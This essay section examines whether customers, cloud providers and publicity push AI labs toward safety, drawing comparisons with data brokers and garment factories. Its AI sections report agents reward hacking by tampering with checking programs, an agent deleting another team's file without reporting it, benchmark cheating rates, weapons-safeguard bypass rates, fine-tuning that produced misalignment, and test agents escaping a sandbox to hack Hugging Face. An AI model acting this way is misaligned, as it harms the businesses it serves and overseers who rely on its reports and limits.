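Fine-tuning can weaken the protections that are supposed to come with a model. A business that trains a model further on its own documents to make it better at one job might change how it behaves on unrelated subjects without realising. *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* describes an independent 2025 study led by the AI researcher Owain Evans. After further training on computer code with security flaws, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o, including on gender roles, which have nothing to do with code.

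The researchers deliberately chose flawed training material. Training a model on a shop's old customer-service emails is much milder, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes trouble. It does show that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. It also suggests that the risk can differ between models from the same lab, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4o safely would have to check again after moving to GPT-4.1.

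A system card is of limited help here because it describes the model before the customer changes it. OpenAI's 95.9% figure for self-harm conversations applies to GPT-5.5 as OpenAI tested it. After a customer trains the model on 10,000 sales calls, someone has to rerun the test to find out whether the figure still holds.

A lab that provides fine-tuning on its own servers could screen the customer's training material beforehand, run its safety tests on the finished version and monitor how people use it. But each check protects only one customer's product. OpenAI can test GPT-5.5 once and use the results for every business that rents it, whereas testing 1,000 fine-tuned versions a year, at a hypothetical $2,000 each, would cost another $2 million for products in which few people would see OpenAI's name. A lab that responded only to reputational pressure would probably test its largest customers'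 versions and leave other businesses to test their own. Once a lab has published a model's weights, it can't insist on any of these checks.

In the 2025 study, OpenAI got the blame for what GPT-4.1 did after researchers had retrained it. The headline named OpenAI's model, and readers could easily have missed the retraining. The model was named because the researchers were comparing labs' models and identified each one. If something goes wrong with a fine-tuned model that a company sells under its own brand, the company has no reason to reveal which lab's model it started from, unless it wants to shift the blame. Customers would complain to the company, and the lab could keep selling the original model with its safety scores unchanged.

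## Whether business customers press labs for safety

A software supplier that finds a fault in a lab's model can threaten to buy from another lab. The threat works only if the supplier could switch and the lost revenue would matter to the lab. It makes the public safer only if the fault could also hurt other people.

### How much a large customer matters

Anthropic disclosed in a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters that two unnamed customers had each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Either could have seriously damaged the company by leaving. 龙, citing the same draft, reports that most of the large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

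By 2026 Anthropic depended less on any one customer. Sacra reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that the top five together supplied about 25%. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) gives the same figure for the top five. This is consistent with the draft because total revenue was much larger by then. The top five's share was falling during 2026. It was 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half if the same five companies led throughout.

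In dollars, though, the largest customers matter more than before. They accounted for a quarter of nine months' revenue, which is about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. That average is three times what either of the two largest customers paid in all of 2025.

Most business customers have far less influence. By Sacra's figures, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they paid $26.1 billion. The average was about $2.2 million, or 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' doubt about customers' power, at least when a company complains alone. Customers would have more power if a fault annoyed thousands of them at once.

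### How easily customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. At the end of September 2026, it had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two months' sales at the rate Sacra estimates for October. But as more companies take the discount, fewer will be free to leave over a safety problem.

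Hopkins and colleagues pointed out that changing models can also mean rebuilding and retesting a product. Some companies avoid much of that work by always using models from two labs. Sacra describes companies that buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move tasks between them whenever a new release does something better.

Business customers do switch providers, but often for performance or price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. A lab that fears losing such customers has a reason to cut back on safeguards that use a lot of computing power, such as the monitoring OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra.

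Losing customers would hurt Anthropic more than most suppliers. A company that loses a sale usually saves the cost of making the product. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and Kahn reports that it owes much of this however little its customers use. It could use idle computers for research, but it would still have to pay for them.

### What buyers ask for

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes in unusual detail what one large buyer wanted. The Pentagon was demanding about security and vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

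The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's model. It had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under rules that already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

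Anthropic had also accepted that it would see very little of what the Pentagon did with Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't block anything. In its appeal brief in a parallel case, Anthropic (2026) says that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company can't access it and has no technical way to switch it off. A military has good reasons to keep suppliers out of its secrets, but the Pentagon's demand for security left Anthropic less able to notice if somebody used Claude to harm others.

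An ordinary business won't want autonomous weapons, but it has little financial reason to pay for protecting strangers. A bank, for example, worries mainly about its own records. A filter that stops a criminal from designing a poison may even interfere with a hospital's work.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. That was probably sensible, since disease researchers may need answers that strangers shouldn't get. But customers complain when a model refuses a reasonable request and rarely praise a refusal that stopped an attack on someone else, so a lab that listens only to its customers will hear mostly about safeguards that are too strict.

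Some customers break the rules. Anthropic attributes 5–7% of its revenue to violations of its policies or terms, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this is distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation because it helps competitors, but it has less reason to turn away a paying customer whose violations hurt only third parties.

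### When an unsafe agent hurts its owner

Some safety problems cost the buyer money. One is reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to look successful without properly doing what it was asked, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its work. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and the tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat in this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

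In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A business would pay for that agent and also have to replace the file.

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the table gives results for eight of them. Some of these results come from the tracker and the rest from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

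| Model | Lab | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that ran 1,000 such tasks would expect about eight dishonest results from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the real rates could be lower. Even so, a buyer comparing these agents has a strong selfish reason to prefer the more honest ones.

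That preference could protect other people too. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Gray Swan's other tests show a similar overlap. The company also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% with Astra and 6.2% with Neon. GPT-6.2 Sol came between them on both tests, as it did on cheating. A business that picked Astra only for its honesty would also have got the strongest weapons safeguards of the three. But three models from two labs are too few to show that these qualities usually go together. And if customers choose a model only for its honesty, their money gives the lab no reason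 to improve its weapons safeguards.

Buyers can act on cheating only if they find out about it, and a successful cheat makes the work look finished. The team that lost its file would notice eventually, but a company whose agent had tampered with its own tests might be satisfied with the results for months. Until recently, buyers who wanted to compare models on safety had to rely mostly on the labs' own evaluations. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan built the tracker partly to help businesses judge the risks. The lab's name is not much of a guide. A shop whose supplier says only that its chatbot runs on Gemini could be using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated nearly eight times as often as the newer Gemini 4 Neon.

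### What customers did when labs got into trouble

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA describes this as a prominent case of reward hacking, because the agents were trying to do better on a cybersecurity evaluation. A business that used OpenAI's models for customer service lost nothing, but it might have worried that an agent it rented would attack someone from the business's network and leave the business to explain what had happened.

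Four months later, OpenAI's newest agents cheated less than any others in Gray Swan's test. Customers may have pushed for that, but OpenAI had enough reason to fix the problem anyway, since hacking another company invites lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's total sales wouldn't show whether customers pushed, because a customer who dislikes the risk may keep buying for the performance.

xAI's Grok poses the same difficulty. The chatbot's offensive replies have repeatedly made the news, and a government or business contract signed after one of these scandals would show that at least one buyer was willing to overlook it. It would not reveal how many others had quietly ruled Grok out.

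The Pentagon affair is easier to study because Anthropic sued and needed to show that it was losing business. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, even on non-military work. The table lists customers' responses, as Anthropic's executives and lawyer described them to the court. Most come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, and the pharmaceutical company's request comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban*.

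| Customer | Response | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner working for the US Food and Drug Administration | Switched from Claude to a competitor's model | Over $100 million in expected sales |
| Financial institutions | Negotiations disrupted | About $180 million combined |
| Customer not identified | Paused a contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | Halved its contract | $10 million to $5 million |
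| A pharmaceutical company | Asked to shorten its contract by 10 months | No figure |

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. Anthropic gave these accounts to convince a judge that it was being harmed, so they probably include the worst cases. The amounts in the table total about $300 million. If Anthropic had lost all of it in 2026, the loss would have been less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of that year.

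Anthropic's chief financial officer warned that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Its revenue instead rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, though revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. The courts also limited the damage for a time. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September.

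None of these customers had discovered that Claude was dangerous, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any comparable AI model. The financial technology company said it was unwilling to commit to more spending because of the situation with the Pentagon, which arose because Anthropic had refused to drop two safety restrictions and had publicly defended that decision. Customers who wanted to avoid trouble therefore made it more expensive for Anthropic to keep its safety restrictions.

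The designation threatened Anthropic mainly because it could drive away companies that sell to the government, and perhaps their suppliers too. The government's own contracts supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

An intermediary's clients can add to this pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* quotes Jon Chan, a senior managing director at FTI Technology, who said the firm would switch to an OpenAI model if a client were "spooked" by the dispute. The optimistic view relies on this mechanism, in which an intermediary passes its customers' concerns on to the lab. It works when the clients have read about the lab in the news and know that their supplier uses its model, but the shopper with the boots has done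 neither.

Anthropic expects such worries to continue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's public prospectus warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers had another reason to worry in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have good reason to keep another lab's model ready in case this happened again, which would also make it easier to leave Anthropic over a safety problem.

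Business customers can cost a lab as much revenue as a very large consumer boycott. The financial technology company cut $5 million from its contract, which is what about 21,000 people pay for a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month. But the company was protecting itself, which Iacobucci distinguishes from boycotting on other people's behalf, so its reaction doesn't suggest that it would do the same for the pensioner who lost her savings.

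### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company could put far more pressure on a lab than a software supplier can. If Amazon removed Claude from Bedrock, every customer there would have to find another way to buy it, and nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud marketplaces. Amazon could also insist on its own safety tests before listing a new model. Amazon and Google were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, as 龙 reports.

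The same companies would lose a great deal by refusing to sell Claude. They keep about 16% of each marketplace sale, and at that rate the three clouds earned roughly $1.25 billion from selling Claude in the first half of 2026. Anthropic is also one of their largest customers. Kahn puts its future computing purchases from Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceXAI at $389.9 billion or more. All three clouds also own part of Anthropic. Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on its stake in a single quarter, far more than the three clouds' combined sales commissions for the half-year.

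These stakes don't necessarily give the cloud companies a say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares that normally carries no votes. A company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. A cloud company that wanted stronger safeguards would probably have to ask for them as a seller of Anthropic's models or as a supplier.

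Competition makes it harder for cloud companies to press labs for safety. Google sells Gemini alongside Claude, so if it dropped Claude over a safety concern, customers might suspect it of trying to get rid of a competitor. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and sells it computing. It could more easily turn away a small lab that it has no stake in and that buys little computing from it. Cloud companies may therefore be strictest with the labs whose models reach the fewest people.

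Microsoft had several of these interests during the Pentagon dispute. It sells Claude through its cloud, owns part of Anthropic and, according to PYMNTS, had become one of Anthropic's top customers. Microsoft asked the court to block the designation temporarily, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts immediately.

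## How data brokers behave when the public does not know them

Data brokers gather personal information from other companies and from public records, then sell it to businesses such as advertisers, lenders and insurers. Under California law, a company counts as a data broker only if it has no direct relationship with the people whose information it sells. Those people usually don't know the company's name, and they can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't its customers.

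*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of General Motors. In 2024 it emerged that the carmaker was selling its customers' driving records to two brokers without the customers' consent. The brokers turned the records into risk scores for car insurers, and many drivers paid more or couldn't get cover. A driver whose premium rose would have had little reason to suspect a broker.

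The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2014), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine data brokers to hand over information about their practices. One held 700 billion pieces of data. Seven of the nine had shared information with another broker in the study, so even someone who found the broker that sold their details might not find the one that collected them. The FTC concluded that the choices brokers offered people about their data were "largely invisible and incomplete".

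### Requests that brokers ignored

California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, lets residents ask a company what data it has on them, and the company has 45 days to answer. In late 2024 and early 2025, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, tried this with every broker on the state's register. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 454 brokers, excluding duplicates and those the researcher couldn't properly contact. Of these, 195, or 43%, never answered. Six brokers asked for the researcher's full Social Security number, which is very useful to identity thieves, and four of them then never replied.

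van Kempen and colleagues also list earlier tests of the same kind. The table groups them by whether the public usually deals with the companies.

| Companies tested | Does the public deal with them? | Number tested | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data brokers, California | Rarely | 454 | 57% |
| Web tracking services, Europe | Rarely | 36 | 58% |
| People-search websites, both places | Yes | 20 | 82–100% |
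| Android apps, California | Yes | 109 | 81% |
| Common websites, Europe (six studies) | Yes | 40 to 317 per study | 57–93% |
| Smartphone apps, Europe (two studies) | Yes | 144 to 224 per study | 55–83% |

The two groups that the public rarely deals with replied less often than most of the others. People-search websites are a useful comparison because they are also brokers, but they sell reports to anyone who pays and so need the public to find them. However, there were only 20 of them, and some app makers in Europe replied no more often than the obscure brokers.

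The tests also differed in ways unrelated to fame. Researchers who tested websites and apps often picked ones that already had their data, whereas most of the brokers that answered said they had no data on the researcher. A broker with no data may have seen little point in replying, even though the law required it to.

Gueorguieva and colleagues split 250 data brokers into two halves by the number of privacy requests each received, which is a rough guide to how many people know about a broker. In the half with fewer requests, 55% of brokers did not let people use all their privacy rights, compared with 18% in the other half. But the brokers with more requests were more likely to make people solve a puzzle before submitting one (33% against 14%).

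The gap between 55% and 18% probably overstates the effect of public attention. A broker will receive fewer requests if it offers no way to make one. The half with fewer requests also seems to include 50 brokers that published no request figures, and a company that ignores one privacy duty may well ignore others for reasons unrelated to its obscurity.

The law requires brokers to publish those figures, but only 9% of the 522 brokers then on the register had fully complied by late summer 2025. The state can't fine a broker for leaving them out. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that many of the 20 popular non-broker websites they looked at also left out figures, so being well known didn't guarantee compliance with a rule that carried no penalty.

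### Brokers that are hard to find at all

These studies cover only brokers that had registered, which are probably the more law-abiding ones. In 2025 two campaign groups, EFF and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the registers of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* reports that hundreds of brokers had registered in one state but not in another. Some of them may not have needed to register in the other state. CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren’t registering across state lines, privacy groups say* explains that federal law does not define a data broker and each state has written its own law.

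Some registered brokers are also hard to identify. Gueorguieva and colleagues found companies that had identical privacy policies or contact details but never mentioned each other. After the researchers submitted requests, a company that matched none of the brokers they had contacted emailed one researcher asking them to confirm their name. Someone who wanted to complain about that company would have struggled to work out which broker it belonged to, much as a parent would struggle to work out which lab's model a talking toy uses.

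### What exposure changed

The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (2025) reported that 35 of the 499 data brokers then on California's register had added code to keep certain pages out of search results, including pages where people could ask a broker to delete their data. At Telesign, which sells fraud prevention to businesses, people who couldn't find the deletion form through a search engine had to read about 7,000 words into the privacy policy to find the link.

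Twelve of the 35 removed the code soon after reporters contacted them. Two others said they had added it deliberately to avoid spam and would keep it. Most never replied to the reporters.

Senator Maggie Hassan then wrote to five of the brokers in August 2025. Four made their pages easier to find, according to *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by Hassan's side of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The fifth, Findem, ignored the letter and the follow-up messages. The report criticised Findem by name in February 2026, and by May Findem had also removed the code that hid its page. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) found that only eight of the original 35 brokers were still hiding their pages by then.

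Twenty-seven of the 35 brokers removed the code, which is impressive for companies with so little public reputation to protect. But a broker gives up much less by deleting a line of code than by deleting the data it sells. Comscore, which measures media audiences, traced its code to a page it had created in 2003, and Telesign blamed a default setting.

Publicity also doesn't explain every case. IQVIA Digital, a health data company, first told the committee that it had no plans to remove the code. It then moved its form to an outside supplier's page that happened not to have the code, under a contract it had signed before the investigation came out. At least ten other brokers changed after the first wave without getting a letter from Hassan. They may have been reacting to the news coverage, preparing for stricter rules or just redesigning their websites.

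The reporters and the senator weren't customers of these brokers, but they could draw a regulator's attention. A broker that didn't care what the public thought still had reason to worry about a fine. Tom Kemp, who ran California's privacy agency, told The Markup that the agency had reproduced the findings and that hiding such a page could be a first sign that a company was dodging its duties.

### Equifax and National Public Data

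Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, is a broker that the public has heard of. In 2017 hackers exploited a software flaw that the company already knew about and exposed the personal information of 147 million people. After Equifax announced the breach, its shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week, and its chief executive left that month.

Equifax kept most of its customers after its 2017 data breach, and its revenue was about $3.4 billion in both 2017 and 2018. Lenders buy its credit reports, and the breach hadn't made those reports any less useful to them. The people whose data was exposed had reason to be angry, but they couldn't move their records to a competitor.

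Victims of the Equifax breach got some money through the legal system instead. Equifax agreed to pay up to $425 million in compensation, capped at $20,000 per person. The Joint Economic Committee Minority estimates the cost of data breaches by assuming that just over 30% of victims suffer identity theft, that 58–69% of those lose money, and that the typical loss is $200. For Equifax, this comes to between $5.4 billion and $6.4 billion, so the compensation would cover at most 8% of the losses. The true share could be higher, because the estimate attributes all identity theft among the victims to the breach, and some of them would have suffered it anyway.

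National Public Data was much less famous than Equifax. Its 2023 breach exposed the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of an estimated 270 million Americans, nearly twice as many people as the Equifax breach. California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2025) sought to fine the company $46,000 for failing to register as a data broker, not for the breach. That amount equals 230 days at the standard rate of $200 a day.

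The obscure company, National Public Data, faced a class action and filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, while Equifax stayed in business. Being unknown did not protect National Public Data once its breach was in the news. Obscurity probably mattered more before that, when hardly anyone knew the company held their records, so few people could ask it to delete them. The company was also small, and a bankrupt broker can't pay 270 million people much.

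Equifax may be more careful now. When the Irvine researcher asked the three big credit bureaus for their records, only one replied. Van Kempen and colleagues don't name it, but they list a credit reporting agency in Georgia, where Equifax has its headquarters, that sent a credit report by post. If this was Equifax, the bureau with the worst scandal was the only one to reply, though a single request can't show that the scandal was the reason.

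### California's deletion system

California has tried to let people get their data deleted without knowing any broker's name. Its Delete Act of 2023 created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where residents can send one request telling every registered broker to delete their data. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened DROP to the public in January 2026. Brokers have had to act on the requests since August 1 and can be fined $200 a day for deleting data late.

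*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. The total is more than 120 million deletions in under four months of compulsory processing. When the Irvine researcher asked brokers one at a time, only 22 of the 454 sent any data.

Brokers may have been hiding data from the researcher, but part of this gap could have more innocent explanations. The right to see one's data doesn't cover information that is already public, and brokers may have to disclose only what they collected in the past year. DROP covers more of what brokers hold, including their guesses about a person. It is also unclear what counts as one deletion, and the brokers report the deletions themselves, as Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, a privacy app company's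 blog. Reporters began an independent check in June, when The Markup asked readers in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) to help test whether brokers obey.

CalPrivacy has also been fining companies. The table shows some of the fines it announced in 2026.

| Company | Business | What it did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalesIntel | Data broker | Registered late | $36,400 |
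| Datamasters | Data broker | Failed to register | $45,000, and a ban on selling Californians' data |
| Cybba | Data broker | Failed to register | $52,400 |
| LocateSmarter | Data broker | Registered late and demanded partial Social Security numbers from people opting out | $116,490 |
| Ford | Carmaker | Made people prove their identity before opting out | $375,703 |
| Hertz | Car rental | Broke the Consumer Privacy Act | $1.55 million |

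The ban probably hurt Datamasters more than the $45,000 fine. The other brokers' fines were small. SalesIntel, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts according to CalPrivacy (2026), was fined $36,400, equivalent to $200 a day for 182 days.

CalPrivacy fined Ford and Hertz much more than the brokers, but under a different law. It fined most of the brokers under the Delete Act, which sets a fixed daily rate, so the larger fines don't mean that famous companies treat people's data worse. Still, Ford and Hertz broke privacy law even though they are well known. So did S&P Global, the financial information company, which blamed an administrative error for its failure to register, according to Citrus Heights Messenger's *Marketing Firm Fined for Selling Health Data* (2026).

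Registration doesn't guarantee honesty either. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (September 2026) warned that some brokers had given the state incorrect details about what data they collected and who received it. The agency can fine them $200 for each day an error stays on the register, even if it was unintentional.

### How closely AI labs resemble brokers

A lab whose model runs in a white-label product is like a data broker in that the people it might harm usually don't know it exists. More than half of the brokers answered a stranger's request, even though few people would have noticed if they hadn't. If labs behaved like brokers, a large minority would neglect the people they might harm, but most would not.

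Brokers, however, have a stronger motive to behave badly than AI labs do. A broker that deletes somebody's record has less to sell, whereas a lab that makes its model less likely to give a child dangerous advice still has the whole model to sell. The shoe shop also wants its shoppers to come back, so it has some reason to complain to its supplier about a bad chatbot. An advertiser that buys a list of names has little reason to care whether the people on it are happy with the broker. Both differences suggest that the record of data brokers is too pessimistic a guide to how AI labs will behave.

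On the other hand, brokers are easier to investigate than labs whose models are sold through other companies. The Markup could check 499 brokers because California publishes a register with a link to each one's privacy page. Nobody keeps a similar list of the shops, toys and debt collectors' chatbots that run on a particular lab's model. A reporter who wanted to do a similar check on AI would first have to find the products, and then work out which lab's model each one used.

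The comparison with data brokers is weakest for labs such as OpenAI and Google, which have very large consumer audiences. A typical broker has no consumer product that people could stop using in protest. If a white-label toy running on an OpenAI model harmed a child and the press found out, ChatGPT subscribers could cancel, so OpenAI has more to lose than an unknown broker.

General Motors is a closer match for those labs. It had a famous name and millions of customers, but its reputation with car buyers didn't stop it from selling its customers' driving records through a part of its business that they couldn't see. After the sales came to light, it reached a settlement with the FTC that bars it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

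## What public pressure on brands did in contract manufacturing

Clothing factories are as little known to the public as data brokers, but they work for some of the world's most famous companies. From the early 1990s, campaigners who could not shame a factory in Indonesia or Bangladesh targeted the brands whose clothes it made. Economists have since measured what happened to the workers, so the clothing industry provides unusually good evidence on whether pressure on a famous company can change how an obscure one behaves.

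A brand like Nike designs and advertises a shoe, then pays an independent factory to make it. If the factory can't finish the order on time or make money at the agreed price, it may pass some of the work to a smaller factory that the brand has never heard of. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) cites an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors. Several often shared a building not designed for industry.

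### How campaigners chose their targets

*Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) describes how the campaign against Nike grew. Jeff Ballinger, who had studied Nike's Indonesian workers with grants from the US government's aid agency, criticised the company in Harper's magazine in 1992. CBS broadcast a report on the workers a year later, and newspaper coverage of sweatshops kept growing until at least 1996.

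American students also put pressure on clothing companies through their universities. Companies need a university's permission to print its logo on a sweatshirt, so students demanded that their universities refuse it to companies that used sweatshops. According to The American Prospect (2001), the protests began with a sit-in at Duke University and spread to more than 100 campuses. The University of California was among those that agreed to restrict the use of their names. The students had no more contact with the factories than other shoppers did, but they could embarrass their universities, whose permission the companies needed.

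Campaigners were unlikely to target smaller clothing companies that didn't advertise much and had no positive image to damage, however badly their suppliers treated workers. This finding comes from research on 151 major clothing companies between 1993 and 2000, summarised by The Society Pages, a sociology website.

### Wages in Indonesia

To find out whether the campaigns helped workers, Harrison and Scorse used Indonesia's compulsory yearly survey of manufacturers, which covers almost all of them. The table shows average yearly pay for unskilled workers, in 1996 dollars.

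| Type of factory | Textiles, clothing and footwear, 1990 to 1996 | Other industries, 1990 to 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $459 to $613 (up 34%) | $483 to $661 (up 37%) |
| Foreign-owned | $756 to $967 (up 28%) | $1,517 to $1,618 (up 7%) |
| Exporting | $623 to $886 (up 42%) | $824 to $905 (up 10%) |

Pay in foreign-owned and exporting factories rose about four times as fast in clothing as in other industries, while in domestic factories it rose at about the same rate in both. The campaigns did not cause all of that gap, because Indonesia's minimum wage more than doubled in real terms over the same period, and clothing exporters paid so little in 1990 that many would have had to raise wages anyway.

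Harrison and Scorse therefore also compared clothing and footwear factories with each other. They identified the districts where campaigners had focused on suppliers to brands such as Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Real wages at foreign-owned and exporting factories there rose 20–25% more than at similar factories elsewhere. Skilled workers' pay didn't show this effect, which makes sense because the campaigns were about the lowest-paid workers.

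Workers at factories that made clothes for Indonesian shoppers seem to have gained little or nothing from the campaigns. The effect at factories that exported for little-known foreign brands is less clear, because Harrison and Scorse grouped factories by district rather than by customer. Some of the factories with large wage rises may have had no famous customers.

The campaigns don't appear to have eliminated many jobs. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the final version of the research, found no significant effect on employment, although the targeted factories invested less and earned lower profits, and small ones were more likely to close. Raising the minimum wage seems to have eliminated more jobs, since employment across Indonesian manufacturing fell by about ten percentage points as the wage rose.

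Higher wages cost the brands little. Factory labour made up about 4% of the price of a $90 Nike shoe in 1998, or $3.60, so a 25% pay rise would have added 90 cents. Nike was also growing quickly and could afford the increase. Harrison and Scorse expected campaigns to achieve less in industries with thin profits and no recognisable brands. They also noted that companies such as Nike had begun moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia, so the gains in Indonesia might not last.

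### How the Rana Plaza brands responded

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, contained five garment factories. *Reputation and (un)fair trade* (Koenig and Poncet, 2019) explains that the architects had planned it for shops and offices. Its owners added three floors without permission, and the factories filled it with heavy machinery. On April 23, 2013, large cracks appeared in the walls and city officials ordered an evacuation, but the factory owners told people to go back to work. The building collapsed the next morning, killing 1,134 people and injuring more than 2,500.

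Within days, the French newspaper Le Figaro predicted that scraps of clothing in the rubble would show which companies had ordered from the factories. Campaigners eventually listed 29 retailers, including Zara, Mango, Benetton and Walmart. A garment often has its brand's name sewn into it, so it is much easier to attribute than a chatbot's reply.

Koenig and Poncet used French customs records, which list each company's imports by month and country, to see what the named companies did next. They compared the nine importers that matched names on the list with the rest of the 1,095 companies that imported textiles from Bangladesh. In a summary of the work, they report that the nine companies' imports from Bangladesh dropped by 37% relative to the other importers' (Koenig and Poncet, 2021).

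The nine companies' total imports didn't fall, so they hadn't lost their customers. They had moved some orders to Portugal, Morocco and Turkey, which are closer to France and which shoppers didn't associate with the disaster. This protected the brands' reputations without helping the people still sewing in Dhaka.

The published version, Koenig and Poncet's *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, reports that France's total textile imports from Bangladesh kept rising after the collapse. The 37% is therefore a shortfall compared with other importers, whose orders were growing. Companies that nobody had linked to the building kept buying, including some that probably used equally dangerous factories. The damage also didn't spread to companies that the public associated with the disaster only because they later signed safety agreements.

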